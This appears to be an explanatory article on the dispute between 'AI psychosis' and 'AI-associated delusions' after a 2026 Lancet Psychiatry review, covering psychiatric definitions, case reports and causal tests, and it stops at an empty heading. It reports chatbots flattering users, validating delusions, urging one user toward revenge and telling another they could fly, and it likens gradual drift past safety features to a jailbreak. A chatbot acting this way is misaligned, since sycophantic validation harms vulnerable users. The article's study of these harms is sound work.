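# "AI psychosis" or "AI-associated delusions": the dispute over terms after the 2026 Lancet Psychiatry review

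## What do "psychosis", "delusion" and "AI psychosis" mean?

"AI psychosis" is an informal name, not a recognised diagnosis, for cases in which a person loses touch with reality during heavy use of an AI chatbot such as ChatGPT. The phrase spread through social media and the press in 2025. In March 2026 the psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin and colleagues published a review of such cases in the medical journal *The Lancet Psychiatry*. The review's title uses the term "AI-associated delusions", while most news reports said "AI psychosis".

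Psychosis is a group of symptoms, and a delusion is one of them, so the press's term, "AI psychosis", covers more than the review's term, "AI-associated delusions". The word "associated" also leaves open whether the chatbot caused the delusions, which clinicians disagree about.

### Symptoms and disorders

Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality. Like fever, it can be a symptom of many illnesses. *Understanding Psychosis*, a guide from the US National Institute of Mental Health, estimates that there are 15 to 100 new cases per 100,000 people each year. Psychosis often begins between the late teens and the mid-twenties.

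A delusion is a fixed false belief that a person holds despite contrary evidence. The most common are persecutory delusions, in which the person believes others are plotting against them or spying on them. In a grandiose delusion, the person believes they have a special power or mission, and in a referential one, that ordinary things such as a television programme carry a private message for them. In *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age*, Bokhari, Osman and colleagues (2026) advise clinicians to look at how firmly the person holds the belief, how much of their attention it takes up, and what distress and disruption it causes, rather than at how plausible it sounds. A belief about being tracked can sound plausible and still be a delusion, because phones and websites really do track their users.

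A hallucination is a perception of something that is not there. The most familiar example is hearing a voice, but any sense can be involved. Computer scientists use the same word for a chatbot's false statements. Carlbring and Andersson (2025), in *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, distinguish the two meanings and cite criticism of the computing use as imprecise and stigmatising. Thought disorder is disorganised thinking, which shows in disorganised speech, where sentences drift from their point or stop making sense.

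In the National Academy of Medicine interview *What is AI Psychosis?*, Ragy Girgis, a Columbia University psychiatrist who studies early psychosis, says any one of four kinds of symptom is enough for psychosis: delusions, hallucinations, disorganised speech or disorganised behaviour. Hudon and Stip (2025), in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”*, take a similar rule from the standard American diagnostic manual, the DSM-5-TR, and add that a serious decline in everyday functioning often accompanies the symptoms. So a person who has only delusions can count as psychotic, even if the word makes most readers think of voices and incoherent speech as well.

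The diagnosis depends on the person's other symptoms, how long they last and what triggered them. Schizophrenia is usually a long-term illness, with delusions, hallucinations and often disorganised thinking and a loss of motivation. In delusional disorder, the delusions persist with few other symptoms, and the person may otherwise live much as before. Mania is a period of abnormally high mood and energy, with racing thoughts, fast talk and little sleep, and is usually part of bipolar disorder. When mania has psychotic features, the delusions are often grandiose. Substance-induced psychosis comes from a drug, alcohol or a medicine. Lack of sleep can also cause psychosis, according to the National Institute of Mental Health, and clinicians typically rule out such causes before they diagnose schizophrenia.

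A chat log is rarely enough to tell which of these it is. Someone who types all night about a plan to rescue the world economy might be manic, have taken a stimulant, or have had a delusional disorder for a year without telling anyone.

### Vulnerability and conviction

The stress-vulnerability model, which Joseph Zubin and Bonnie Spring put forward in 1977, addresses why some people become psychotic under strain and others do not. As Hudon and Stip summarize it, psychosis emerges when an underlying vulnerability meets stress that exceeds the person's capacity to adapt. Vulnerability means anything that raises the risk beforehand, such as genes, differences in brain development, early trauma or habits of thought. The more vulnerable a person is, the less stress it may take for psychosis to emerge.

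Girgis quotes figures showing that about 1% of the general population develops schizophrenia, compared with 5% of people with an affected sibling, 9% of those with an affected parent and around 45% of those with an affected twin. More than half of people with an affected twin therefore don't develop it, so genes can't fully explain the illness. A clean family history doesn't rule out genetic risk, because some people carry new mutations that neither parent had. This makes the model hard to apply to chatbot cases. Doctors often learn that a person was vulnerable only after the breakdown, so a person with no known vulnerability may still have been vulnerable.

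Hudon and Stip treat the chatbot as a source of stress. It is available all night, so the user can lose sleep. It can also take the place of friends and relatives, who would have argued back. They offer this as a framework for research and make no causal claim. To test it, they suggest measuring hours of use, night-time use and emotional intensity, and checking whether these matter more in people with a trauma history, poor sleep or a lasting tendency towards odd beliefs. That work has barely begun. Of the seven articles on AI psychosis in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, published in August 2026, six were conceptual and the seventh tested chatbots on simulated users.

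People hold beliefs with different degrees of conviction, which Girgis describes as percentages. A person may half believe that a neighbour is watching them, or be 99% convinced and still have a slight doubt. Girgis calls the belief a delusion only at 100%. Anything less is an unusual idea or, in clinical terms, an "attenuated" delusion. Specialists in early psychosis rate such ideas on a scale from 0 to 6, where 1 or 2 is typical of healthy people, 3 to 5 is a problem short of delusion, and 6 is fully delusional.

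Nobody can measure the difference between 98% and 99%, and the percentages are best read as a way of describing clinical judgement. But the underlying idea of a continuum has support. Bokhari and colleagues cite a study of 1,202 people outside clinical care, in whom paranoid thoughts ranged continuously from mild to severe, with no separate group at the severe end.

Many people with early symptoms never develop psychosis. Girgis says most of us probably hold some odd ideas, and he considers the process reversible until a person is fully convinced of them. After that, he considers psychosis treatable, usually with lifelong medication, but never curable. The National Institute of Mental Health, by contrast, says recovery is possible and some people who get early treatment never have another episode. Girgis's account fits schizophrenia, his own field, better than it fits psychosis in general,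 which can also result from drugs or lack of sleep and clear up afterwards.

### Older machines, and one that answers

Delusions have drawn on new technology for at least two centuries. Bokhari and colleagues begin their history in 1810, when John Haslam published the case of James Tilly Matthews, who believed that an "air loom" was controlling him with magnetically charged gases. In 1919 the psychoanalyst Viktor Tausk described patients who blamed "influencing machines" for their thoughts, movements and bodily sensations. Slovenian psychiatric records from 1881 to 2000 show a rise in delusions of influence and control after radio and television arrived. Delusions about the internet appeared in a published case in the late 1990s, and some patients had them without ever having used a computer. At a single American outpatient programme, 104 of 201 patients with delusional thinking between 2016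 and 2024 had delusions about technology, often about hacked phones or social media.

Psychiatrists call this pathoplasticity. The basic themes of the illness, such as surveillance and control, stay the same, while the details come from the surrounding culture. Bokhari and colleagues concede that the idea is hard to refute, since any new gadget in a delusion can count as confirmation.

On this view, a delusion about a chatbot is the same kind of delusion as the air loom, but involves newer technology. A chatbot does reply to its user, though, whereas the radio never replied to the listener who thought the newsreader was addressing him. Carlbring and Andersson regard AI psychosis as familiar illness in a contemporary form, but they note that "books and films do not converse" and think that this back-and-forth may change the risk. Girgis compares chatbots with the internet "rabbit holes" where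 his patients found support for unusual ideas before chatbots existed. He thinks chatbots reinforce such ideas more strongly because people take things in more readily from something that talks like a human being.

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict which word is likely to come next. It builds each reply word by word from the conversation so far, so the user's ideas and tone shape what it writes. The exchange appears on screen as messages between two parties. Psychiatrists Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues argue that this layout and the marketing of the products as "assistants" encourage people to treat the software as a friend, partner or therapist.

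Chatbots tend to agree with users mostly because of how they are trained. Developers use people's ratings to adjust the model towards the kinds of answers people like, and people often like to hear that they are right. The result is sycophancy, a tendency to agree with and flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. By contrast, a therapist treating psychosis supports the patient while using questions to weaken the delusion. Hudon and Stip worry that steady validation from a chatbot could undo that work.

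In *Chatbots and delusions* (2025), the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard describes opening a new ChatGPT account and pretending to be at least mildly manic. ChatGPT praised his energy, followed his jumping thoughts and wrote a pitch for a cryptocurrency whose value would follow the planets. When he dropped the pretence and asked whether it could see the problem, it gave a sensible list of the risks. Østergaard admits that this was one conversation, which he held to prove a point and may have steered. It shows that such replies were easy to get from a popular product in 2025, but not how they would affect a patient.

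### From a hypothesis to a label

Two years earlier, in August 2023, Østergaard had published an editorial in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* suggesting that chatbots might trigger delusions in people prone to psychosis. ChatGPT had been out for less than a year. According to Dolan (2025), in *ChatGPT psychosis?*, his reasoning concerned the strain of talking to something that seems alive while knowing that it is a machine, and the chatbot's readiness to confirm far-fetched ideas. He had no verified cases and made up his examples, including a user who believes that a foreign intelligence agency is spying on him through the chatbot. He has since described the concern as speculation at the time. After the editorial, users and relatives began writing to him with stories that resembled his made-up examples. In Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, he said that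 he was now quite certain of a causal link, but that "my personal opinion is quite uninteresting" until someone tests it.

Press reports of cases began to multiply in spring 2025. *Rolling Stone* interviewed people whose partners had come to believe that ChatGPT was a spiritual guide or had given them a cosmic mission. One woman's husband wept as he read her the chatbot's messages, which called him a "spiral starchild". Tangermann's *ChatGPT Users Are Developing Bizarre Delusions* retold these accounts for the technology site Futurism, using the phrase "ChatGPT-induced psychosis". The causal word "induced" was therefore in use almost from the start, although the same article quotes the philosopher Nate Sharadin, who thought the people affected probably had "existing tendencies". OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had just withdrawn an update that made the chatbot excessively flattering, which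 gave the stories an obvious explanation.

In June *The New York Times* reported on Eugene Torres, a Manhattan accountant who at one stage spent up to 16 hours a day with ChatGPT after asking it about the theory that the world is a simulation. Dolan reports that monthly readership of Østergaard's old editorial rose from roughly 100 to more than 1,300 between May and June. This is a measure of attention, and cases may not have risen at a similar rate. By 28 June Futurism was writing of "what's being called 'ChatGPT psychosis'". Slashdot's *People Are Being Committed After Spiraling Into 'ChatGPT Psychosis'* reproduced the passage. Writers had dropped "induced" from the term by then, and they soon dropped "ChatGPT" too.

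The phrase "AI psychosis" became mainstream in August 2025. On the 20th, the BBC's *Microsoft boss troubled by rise in reports of 'AI psychosis'* covered a warning from Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI. The next day, The Philadelphia Inquirer ran a *Washington Post* explainer, *What is ‘AI psychosis’ and how can ChatGPT affect your mental health?* (2025), and PBS News Hour published *What to know about ‘AI psychosis’ from talking to chatbots* (2025) at the end of the month. The *Post* explainer likened the label to "brain rot" and "doomscrolling", other terms coined online for new behaviour. Ashleigh Golden, a Stanford psychologist, told its reporters that the term was not in any diagnostic manual but referred to a "pretty concerning emerging pattern" of chatbots reinforcing delusions. Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist in San Francisco, said that he had admitted a dozen people that year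 with psychosis after they spent excessive time with chatbots.

The label then came into use in psychiatric journals, with reservations. In December 2025, Hudon and Stip used it "strictly as a descriptive and heuristic label" and did not propose a new syndrome.

"AI psychosis" is a popular term, but its meaning is not well settled. The BBC's examples included forming a romantic relationship with a chatbot, which need not involve any false belief. Girgis says that people often apply the term to suicidal thoughts encouraged by a chatbot, though technically it doesn't cover them. He also applies it to a rise in conviction from 20% to 30%, although by his own threshold a person at 30% does not have a delusion.

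## What did the review examine, and why does it say "delusions"?

The review by Morrin and colleagues bases its argument on news stories. *The Lancet Psychiatry* published it as a Personal View, a type of article in which researchers set out their own position. Its title begins *Artificial intelligence-associated delusions and large language models*. In *Characterizing the spiral*, Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026) summarize it as a synthesis of 20 cases reported in the media.

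Morrin had few other sources. Nobody had published a clinical case report when the work began, according to Sim's news article about the review, *AI-Associated Delusions and the Dark Side of Chatbots*. Morrin was also sceptical of the headlines and wondered whether the idea that AI causes psychosis was overstated.

Morrin and colleagues did not conduct a systematic review, in which researchers decide in advance how to search and which reports to accept, and then try to find them all. Nor did they examine patients or their medical records. Their 20 cases illustrate the beliefs reported in the press, but they can't show how common such beliefs are among people who use chatbots heavily. Augustin and colleagues list the weaknesses of this kind of evidence. Most reported cases include no structured psychiatric assessment and no follow-up, and the person's psychiatric history often comes from the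 person or from the press. People also tend to reach the news only when something has gone badly wrong, and nobody knows how many heavy users come to no harm.

### Themes, course and safeguards

Augustin and colleagues list the review's recurring themes as spiritual awakening, AI sentience and romantic attachment. Sim lists them as grandiose, romantic and paranoid, with grandiose delusions the most common. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* helps reconcile the two lists. In it, Tong, Gong and Yao (2026) went through the appendix of cases that Morrin's group had compiled and found four themes: a messianic mission or other grandiose belief, a sentient or godlike AI, love for the chatbot, and persecution or conspiracy.

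One user in the appendix believed they had to save the planet from climate change through a "New Enlightenment" written with a chatbot. Another received the title "spark bearer" for supposedly bringing an AI persona called Lumina to life. A chatbot told a user who wanted revenge, "You should want blood." Augustin and colleagues cite another case from the review, in which a chatbot reportedly told one person they would not fall from a 19-storey building if they truly believed they could fly.

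Morrin and colleagues also propose a typical course, from initial engagement through "epistemic drift" to changed behaviour. Epistemic drift is a gradual shift in what seems true or plausible to a person. Sapatkin (2025), in *How popular AIs may be fueling psychosis*, draws on an earlier version of the paper to explain the idea in more detail. Someone starts using a chatbot for everyday tasks, comes to trust it because it is useful, and moves on to personal, emotional or philosophical questions. The chatbot's agreement strengthens whichever ideas matter most to them, so they spend more time with it and get more agreement, until the cycle is hard to escape.

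Because each step is small, the conversation may never trigger the safety features that would respond to a sudden delusional statement. Morrin and colleagues compare this to a "jailbreak", in which someone uses a series of harmless-looking steps to get a chatbot to produce material it would normally refuse.

Only some of the cases followed this course. Press accounts may also make the progression look tidier than it was, because a journalist reconstructing a breakdown has reason to look for its ordinary beginning. A later paper, *Playing with the dials of belief* (Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues, 2026), reports that heavier use, along with late nights and lost sleep, often seems to come before stronger conviction. It adds that a delusion already under way might drive the heavier use.

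The review's safeguards include digital advance statements. In mental health care, patients write an advance statement while well to set out how they want others to treat them if they become ill again. In the digital version, as Sapatkin describes the earlier proposal, patient and clinician would write instructions for the chatbot that list the themes of past delusions and the early signs of a relapse, and permit it to intervene gently if these return. The patient could also write a calming message to their future self for the chatbot to show then. Morrin's group wants clinicians to ask routinely about chatbot use, and Sim reports that the review calls for users and clinicians to help design the protections.

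These measures are based on the assumption that people will keep using chatbots, and none requires the patient to stop. A weakness is that a patient who is becoming ill could delete the instructions or open a different chatbot.

### The preprint with "psychosis" in its title

The earlier version that Sapatkin describes was a preprint, a paper that researchers post online before other experts have reviewed it. *Delusions by design? How everyday AIs might be fuelling psychosis* drew on 17 cases from news articles published between April and June 2025, and the group last edited it on 22 August 2025. The March 2026 review included three more cases, and its title did not contain the word "psychosis".

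The older title reappeared in July 2026 on a conference abstract, *Delusions by design?* (Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues, 2026), which counts about 15 cases. Researchers normally submit such abstracts months ahead, so the date doesn't show that the group had gone back to the older wording. The abstract uses "AI-associated delusions" in its text and "psychosis" in its title, so the group did not treat the two terms as strict alternatives.

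Morrin was already separating delusions from other symptoms when the preprint still had "psychosis" in its title. In *Truth, Romance and the Divine*, a Scientific American article about the preprint, Morrin said that the people in the 17 cases clearly had delusions, but that there was no sign of hallucinations, thought disorder or anything else "in keeping with a more chronic psychotic disorder such as schizophrenia".

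The preprint did discuss possible effects of chatbots on those other symptoms. Morrin and colleagues thought a chatbot might worsen disorganised thinking because it guesses at the meaning of a garbled message and replies, where a person would ask what it meant. They also thought a chatbot might help some people who hear threatening voices by giving them a friendly, predictable conversation partner to focus on.

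### The argument from symptoms

The case for "delusions" over "psychosis" is that a label should name the symptoms that are present, and the reported cases show delusions but not hallucinations or thought disorder. Sim reports that Morrin reasoned the same way in 2026, considering "AI-associated delusions" the more appropriate term because there was no evidence that AI caused hallucinations or thought disorder.

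James MacCabe, a professor in the Department of Psychosis Studies at King's College London and a co-author of the review, had gone further in September 2025 in Robert Hart's *Wired* article, *AI Psychosis Is Rarely Psychosis at All*. MacCabe accepts that some patients may meet the criteria for a psychotic episode, but sees "no evidence" that AI affects any feature of psychosis other than delusions. Other patients, he says, have only delusions, which is delusional disorder. He therefore calls "AI psychosis" a misnomer and prefers "AI delusional disorder". O'Toole (2025), in *AI psychosis, AI delusional disorder*, copied the article's main passages to the American Dialect Society's mailing list.

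Morrin and MacCabe make slightly different claims. Morrin told Scientific American which symptoms the people in the news stories had, while MacCabe is talking about which symptoms a chatbot can influence. If a man with schizophrenia heard voices and ChatGPT supported his delusions, he would be a counterexample to the claim that these cases involve no hallucinations. MacCabe could still reply that the chatbot had nothing to do with the voices.

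### Is "psychosis" the wrong word?

Delusions alone are enough for psychosis, so MacCabe's preferred diagnosis is a kind of psychosis, and Girgis lists it as one in the National Academy of Medicine interview. "AI psychosis" is therefore a broad but correct description of these cases.

Clinicians use the word this way. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who believed that online media were sending him coded messages about a mission. He avoided drinking water in case it dissolved the messages. He denied having hallucinations and showed no thought disorder, but he was still diagnosed with first-episode psychosis.

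Morrin's comparison with schizophrenia is narrow. If the cases lack hallucinations and disordered thought, they probably don't look much like typical schizophrenia, but schizophrenia is only one of the psychotic disorders. In August 2026 Morrin and colleagues made a similar point, writing that the cases are best understood as delusions forming or strengthening in conversation with an AI model, "rather than as a primary psychotic disorder". A primary psychotic disorder is an illness, such as schizophrenia, in which the psychosis isn't caused by a drug or another medical condition. A clinician would need to examine a person to determine whether they have one, because news stories don't provide enough information.

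In *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) also note that available accounts mention hallucinations and thought disorder far less often than delusions, so they define "AI psychosis" around delusional beliefs. They keep the popular term because clinicians, researchers and the public already use it.

This works well enough in a journal article, where the definition is on the same page as the term, but someone who sees only a headline may well imagine a person hearing voices. "Delusions" is more informative for that reader, which is a good reason to prefer it even if "psychosis" isn't wrong.

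### Symptoms that a news story can miss

The claim that the cases lack hallucinations and thought disorder depends on what reporters learned and chose to print. An expert interviewed for the Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026) warned against drawing too many conclusions from media reports, which may leave out medical context such as a family history of schizophrenia.

The same could be true of symptoms. Many of the stories quote chat logs, which show a person's beliefs much better than anything else. A log won't show that someone hears voices unless they mention it. Disorganised writing might appear in the full log, but reporters have reason to quote sentences that readers can follow. A symptom's absence from a news story is therefore weak evidence that the person didn't have it.

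Doctors have since recorded some of the missing symptoms in patients who used chatbots heavily. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who heard the voices of ancestors and politicians after three months of exchanges with a chatbot. She also had a fever and had gone a week without sleep. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman who arrived at hospital in a disorganised state. As well as delusions, she had pressured speech, which is fast and hard to interrupt, and flight of ideas, in which thoughts jump quickly between subjects.

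In a third report, *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, Shah and Morrin (2026) describe a man in his thirties who had taken psilocybin, ketamine and cocaine. They found no hallucinations, which they present as consistent with the media cases. But they also recorded disorganised communication and flight of ideas, which a news story might have described only as fast talking.

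Flight of ideas is typical of mania, which the doctors diagnosed or considered in all three patients. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes another patient with mania. For people like these, "delusions" covers one symptom of a wider illness but not the racing thoughts, high mood and sleeplessness. "Psychosis" also leaves out the high mood.

Morrin told Scientific American that the 17 cases showed no hallucinations or disordered thought. Morrin's August 2026 paper instead calls these symptoms "uncommon" in the review's case series. The series had grown in the meantime, so both statements may be accurate, but "uncommon" is the safer wording.

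It is hard to refute MacCabe's claim with cases like these. A doctor can accept that the girl heard voices and still doubt that a chatbot contributed, given her fever and lack of sleep. But the same doubt applies to delusions. Augustin and colleagues state that no reported case has established that a chatbot caused one. However, a chat log can show a chatbot agreeing with a delusion and adding details to it, whereas there is no comparable record of a chatbot contributing to a voice. This supports treating delusions as the symptom most closely tied to chatbot use, but it is not enough to show that other symptoms are unaffected, especially since few researchers have looked.

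### Does "delusional disorder" fit?

MacCabe's proposed term uses the name of a diagnosis, "delusional disorder", but many of the patients turn out to have a different diagnosis. The review's term avoids this problem.

The best figures come from *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026), a search of the records of 215,712 patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. The search found 28 patients whose notes described chatbot use that had worsened their psychosis. None of the 28 had delusional disorder as their main diagnosis. Eight had unspecified psychosis, seven had schizophrenia, seven had bipolar disorder with psychotic features and three had brief psychotic disorder. One each had psychotic depression, schizophreniform disorder (a shorter illness resembling schizophrenia) and substance-induced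 psychosis.

Bergson and colleagues included only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder. This doesn't explain why none of the 28 had a diagnosis of delusional disorder, because that is a psychotic disorder too, and a patient in one of the comparison groups had it. But the sample was small and came from a single medical centre. Doctors also often use "unspecified psychosis" when they don't yet know enough to be more precise, so some of the eight patients with that diagnosis may later be diagnosed with delusional disorder. The study counted diagnoses, not symptoms, so it can't show how many of the 28 had hallucinations.

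Tong and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the media cases. They argue that people with delusional disorder typically have beliefs that could be true, such as that they are being followed, and often keep up their daily lives. The people in the news stories often had bizarre beliefs and changed dramatically. Tong and colleagues think this looks more like schizophrenia, although they agree that hallucinations are uncommon.

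Part of this objection is out of date, because the American diagnostic manual has allowed bizarre delusions in delusional disorder since 2013. The point about daily life is stronger, since Olisaeloka and colleagues found accounts of lost jobs and broken relationships, though a delusion alone can end a marriage. Tong and colleagues expect that some cases will prove to be delusional disorder, but their objection is a reason not to call all of them that.

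"AI-associated delusions" avoids this difficulty because a doctor can use the term before knowing which illness is behind the delusions. Even so, some people have used MacCabe's version. Shah and Morrin mention "AI-associated delusional disorder" as one of the names in circulation.

### Beliefs that may not be delusions

Even "delusion" may be too strong a word for some of the cases. A delusion has to be fixed, and reporters can seldom measure how firmly someone holds a belief. Augustin and colleagues concede that it is often unclear whether a reported case is a new psychotic episode, a flare-up of an undiagnosed illness or a "delusion-like" belief below the threshold for diagnosis.

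Olisaeloka and colleagues retell the case of a man who asked ChatGPT for help with his son's assignment and within three weeks was convinced that he had invented a groundbreaking mathematical formula. He became anxious and paranoid, hardly slept and lost his appetite. He had no previous psychiatric diagnosis. His belief could have been a grandiose delusion, or it could have begun as an ordinary mistake by someone who relied on the chatbot to check the mathematics. To tell the two apart, a clinician would want to know how he responded when somebody competent showed him the error.

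Psychiatrists use the term "overvalued idea" for a belief that dominates a person's life and that the person defends passionately, but that is less fixed than a delusion and often develops understandably from their experience. Tong and colleagues think the reported cases probably include overvalued ideas that chatbots have reinforced, along with true psychotic illness and mania or depression. They also think the existing reports aren't enough to tell these apart reliably.

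Morrin and colleagues consider a related concept, the "extreme overvalued belief". This is a strong, emotionally charged conviction that members of a subculture typically share, and it need not be psychotic in origin. A person who adopts the doctrine of an extremist group might hold one. The concept explains how someone could become completely convinced of something strange without being mentally ill. Morrin and colleagues also note that the comparison is limited, because a group's members confirm each other's beliefs, whereas a chatbot often repeats the user's own belief back to them, and no wider community needs to share it.

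One practical test is to take the chatbot away for a while. According to Morrin and colleagues, a short break weakens the conviction in some cases, but in others the belief persists, which may point to an underlying vulnerability to psychosis. A belief that fades after a few days offline was probably not very fixed. The test is imperfect because people who stop using a chatbot often start sleeping again and see other people more, and either change could explain the improvement.

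Some people who come to Morrin's attention may have no delusions. Morrin and colleagues know of cases in which compulsive chatbot use did more harm than any belief. The person becomes absorbed in a project with the chatbot that feels hugely important, has an elevated mood resembling mania, and neglects food, sleep and other people. Neither "psychosis" nor "delusions" describes this well. Morrin and colleagues warn clinicians against calling every case "AI psychosis" and ask them to consider alternatives, including mood disorders, drug effects, dementia and a form of obsessive-compulsive disorder in which the person keeps asking for reassurance.

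The narrower term helps somewhat, provided that people use it strictly. Augustin and colleagues reserve "AI-associated delusions" for persistent false beliefs that a person develops through sustained exchanges with a chatbot. They exclude emotional harm and misplaced trust in the software. The term therefore doesn't cover someone who falls in love with a chatbot knowing that it is a program, or someone whose suicidal thoughts a chatbot encouraged, although the popular label "AI psychosis" often covers both.

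Even a strict definition may become harder to apply. Psychiatrists judge a delusion partly by whether people around the patient share the belief, which is why they don't count the beliefs of an established religion as delusions. Morrin and colleagues expect this comparison to become less useful as more people form their views in private conversation with a chatbot. They suggest that psychiatrists may eventually have to rely less on the content of a belief and more on how flexibly the person thinks about it and how well they function.

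## Why "associated" and not "caused" or "induced"?

The March 2026 review left open whether talking to a chatbot can cause psychosis in someone with no earlier vulnerability to it. Morrin has called "AI-associated delusions" a "more agnostic" term than "AI psychosis", because a doctor can use it without taking a position on what caused the delusions.

"AI psychosis" has no causal word, but many people read it as causal, as they do "altitude sickness". Karthik Sarma, a trainee psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), objects to the phrase in UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?* because he thinks it implies that AI causes the psychosis directly, "which may not be true". He prefers "AI-associated psychosis". Sarma shares Morrin's caution about cause but keeps the word "psychosis", which Morrin dropped.

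### What would have happened without the chatbot?

One way to compare the causal words is to ask what someone who uses them believes would have happened to the same person without a chatbot (the counterfactual).

| Word | What the speaker claims about the person without the chatbot |
|---|---|
| Associated | Nothing. The delusions and the chatbot use went together, for whatever reason. |
| Exacerbated | The person would have been ill anyway, but less severely or later. |
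| Induced | The episode would not have happened when it did, because the chatbot set it off. |
| Caused | The episode would not have happened. The chatbot may have been the only cause or one of several. |

"Exacerbated", "amplified" and "worsened" are also causal claims. A doctor who writes "exacerbated" because "induced" is unproven still needs evidence that the patient would have done better without the chatbot. The distinction between the two words is also not always clear. Sarma counts it as exacerbation if a chatbot brings forward an episode that would have happened anyway, but if the episode came ten years early, most families would say the chatbot had caused it.

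"Caused" is also ambiguous because it can refer to a sole cause or a contributing one. In their August 2026 paper, Morrin and colleagues suggest that chatbot use is in most cases "a precipitating, perpetuating or contextual factor" and not "uniquely causal". A precipitating factor sets off an episode and a perpetuating factor keeps it going, and most people would call both causes. Morrin and colleagues are rejecting the idea that a chatbot is the sole cause, but few psychiatrists would propose a sole cause for any psychosis.

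Some writers use "induced" without meaning that AI caused the psychosis. Tong and colleagues prefer "AI-induced psychosis" to "AI psychosis" for its "greater etiological precision", meaning precision about causes. But they also say that they use "induced" "phenomenologically rather than causally", to describe how the cases look, and that a chatbot may only supply the theme of an existing illness. These claims seem inconsistent, because a word that makes no claim about cause can't add precision about cause. Readers who see only the paper's title also won't know about the disclaimer. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) likewise calls the Vanderbilt cases "AI-induced psychosis", while reporting that the chatbot rarely set off new symptoms in those patients.

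Even "associated" can overstate the evidence. In statistics, two things are associated if they occur together more often than they would by chance, and 20 news stories can't show that. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in late 2025, according to Østergaard. At the usual estimate of 15 to 100 new cases of psychosis per 100,000 people a year, that many people would have between 120,000 and 800,000 new cases annually even if chatbots had no effect. Some of those people would, by coincidence, have been using ChatGPT heavily when they fell ill. So "associated" in the review's term can only have its everyday meaning, that the delusions and the chatbot use were connected in time or in content.

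### How to test for a cause

Doctors face a similar problem when a patient falls ill after starting a new medicine. Drug-safety specialists check whether the illness began after the patient started the drug, eased when the patient stopped (a positive de-challenge), and came back if the patient took it again (a positive re-challenge). Doctors also need to rule out other explanations.

According to *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals*, a positive re-challenge is among the strongest evidence that a drug is responsible, especially if nothing else could explain the relapse. A positive de-challenge is weaker evidence, because some illnesses come and go on their own. If the patient was also treated for the symptoms, doctors can't tell what effect stopping the drug had.

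Hospital admission usually confounds a chatbot de-challenge (stopping use to see whether symptoms fade). The patient may lose access to the chatbot, but also gets medication, a regular routine and a break from any recreational drugs. The man treated by Shah and Morrin had a care plan that included "no ChatGPT", but he also began taking an antipsychotic during the same admission. Østergaard's patient kept using ChatGPT on the ward while his symptoms seemed to fade, but this is weak evidence against a causal role for the chatbot because he later said he had still been psychotic at discharge and had known what to say to get out.

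The closest thing to a re-challenge is the relapse that Pierre and colleagues report. Their patient's delusions returned three months after her first episode, when she was again using ChatGPT heavily. But by then her psychiatrist had stopped her antipsychotic and restarted her stimulant medication, and she had lost sleep while travelling. She also found the newer version of ChatGPT "much harder to manipulate", and the delusions came back largely without its encouragement. No doctor could ethically ask a recovered patient to resume heavy use with other factors controlled, so any re-challenge will probably happen by accident, with several things changing at once.

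Population data allow a different test, because companies release new models on known dates. Psychiatric News reports that 24 of the 28 chatbot-linked cases at Vanderbilt came after OpenAI released GPT-4o, a notably sycophantic model, in May 2024. The study covered December 2022 to mid-April 2026, so if the cases had been spread evenly over time, about 16 would have come after the release. Harm from GPT-4o could explain the excess, but so could wider chatbot use or doctors beginning to ask patients about chatbots.

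None of these tests can show whether a particular person would have fallen ill without a chatbot. Østergaard's patient is certain that he would never have fallen ill without ChatGPT. Østergaard agrees, but concedes that nobody knows what would have happened. The patient's opinion deserves some weight because he knows better than anyone how the ideas developed, but he can't know how those months would have gone without ChatGPT.

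### Which came first?

A developing illness can also lead someone to use a chatbot, which is known as reverse causation. In UCSF Magazine, Sarma gives the example of a patient with bipolar disorder who takes a lot of showers during manic episodes. The showers are an early sign of the mania and don't cause it. Heavy chatbot use may be a similar sign, if people who are becoming psychotic talk to chatbots more and bring up their delusions.

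There are good reasons to expect this. Morrin and colleagues suggest that people may turn to a chatbot for reassurance when the world has already begun to seem unpredictable or frightening. Julia Sheffield, one of the Vanderbilt researchers, told Psychiatric News that people in the early stages of psychosis are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them. Someone who is manic may also want to talk at four in the morning, when most friends are asleep but a chatbot is available.

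When delusions follow chatbot use, the order of events is weaker evidence of causation than it seems. Tong and colleagues note that anxiety, depression and irritability usually appear two to four weeks before the first delusions or hallucinations. Suppose a man starts confiding in ChatGPT on 1 March and is deluded by 20 March. He may already have been in this early phase when he started. His family might still date the illness from his chatbot use, because that was the first change they noticed.

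Even if an illness leads a person to a chatbot, the chatbot's replies could then make the illness worse. Sheffield thinks this could happen to people who are at high risk of psychosis or in its early stages. A third factor might also explain both the chatbot use and the illness. For example, a stimulant drug could both keep someone up all night with a chatbot and make them psychotic.

Chat logs are probably the best way to separate these possibilities, because they preserve the order of the messages. Augustin and colleagues recommend them to clinicians as a record of how beliefs developed. If a user announces a cosmic mission in the first message, the belief came before the conversation. If the idea first appears in one of the chatbot's replies, and the user doubts it for a week before accepting it, the case for a causal role is much stronger. Sarma's group is inviting patients at UCSF's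 psychiatric clinics to share their logs, and will compare them with what it knows about the patients' mental health. Even a complete log can't show what someone believed before the first message, or what they kept to themselves.

### The test for drug-induced psychosis

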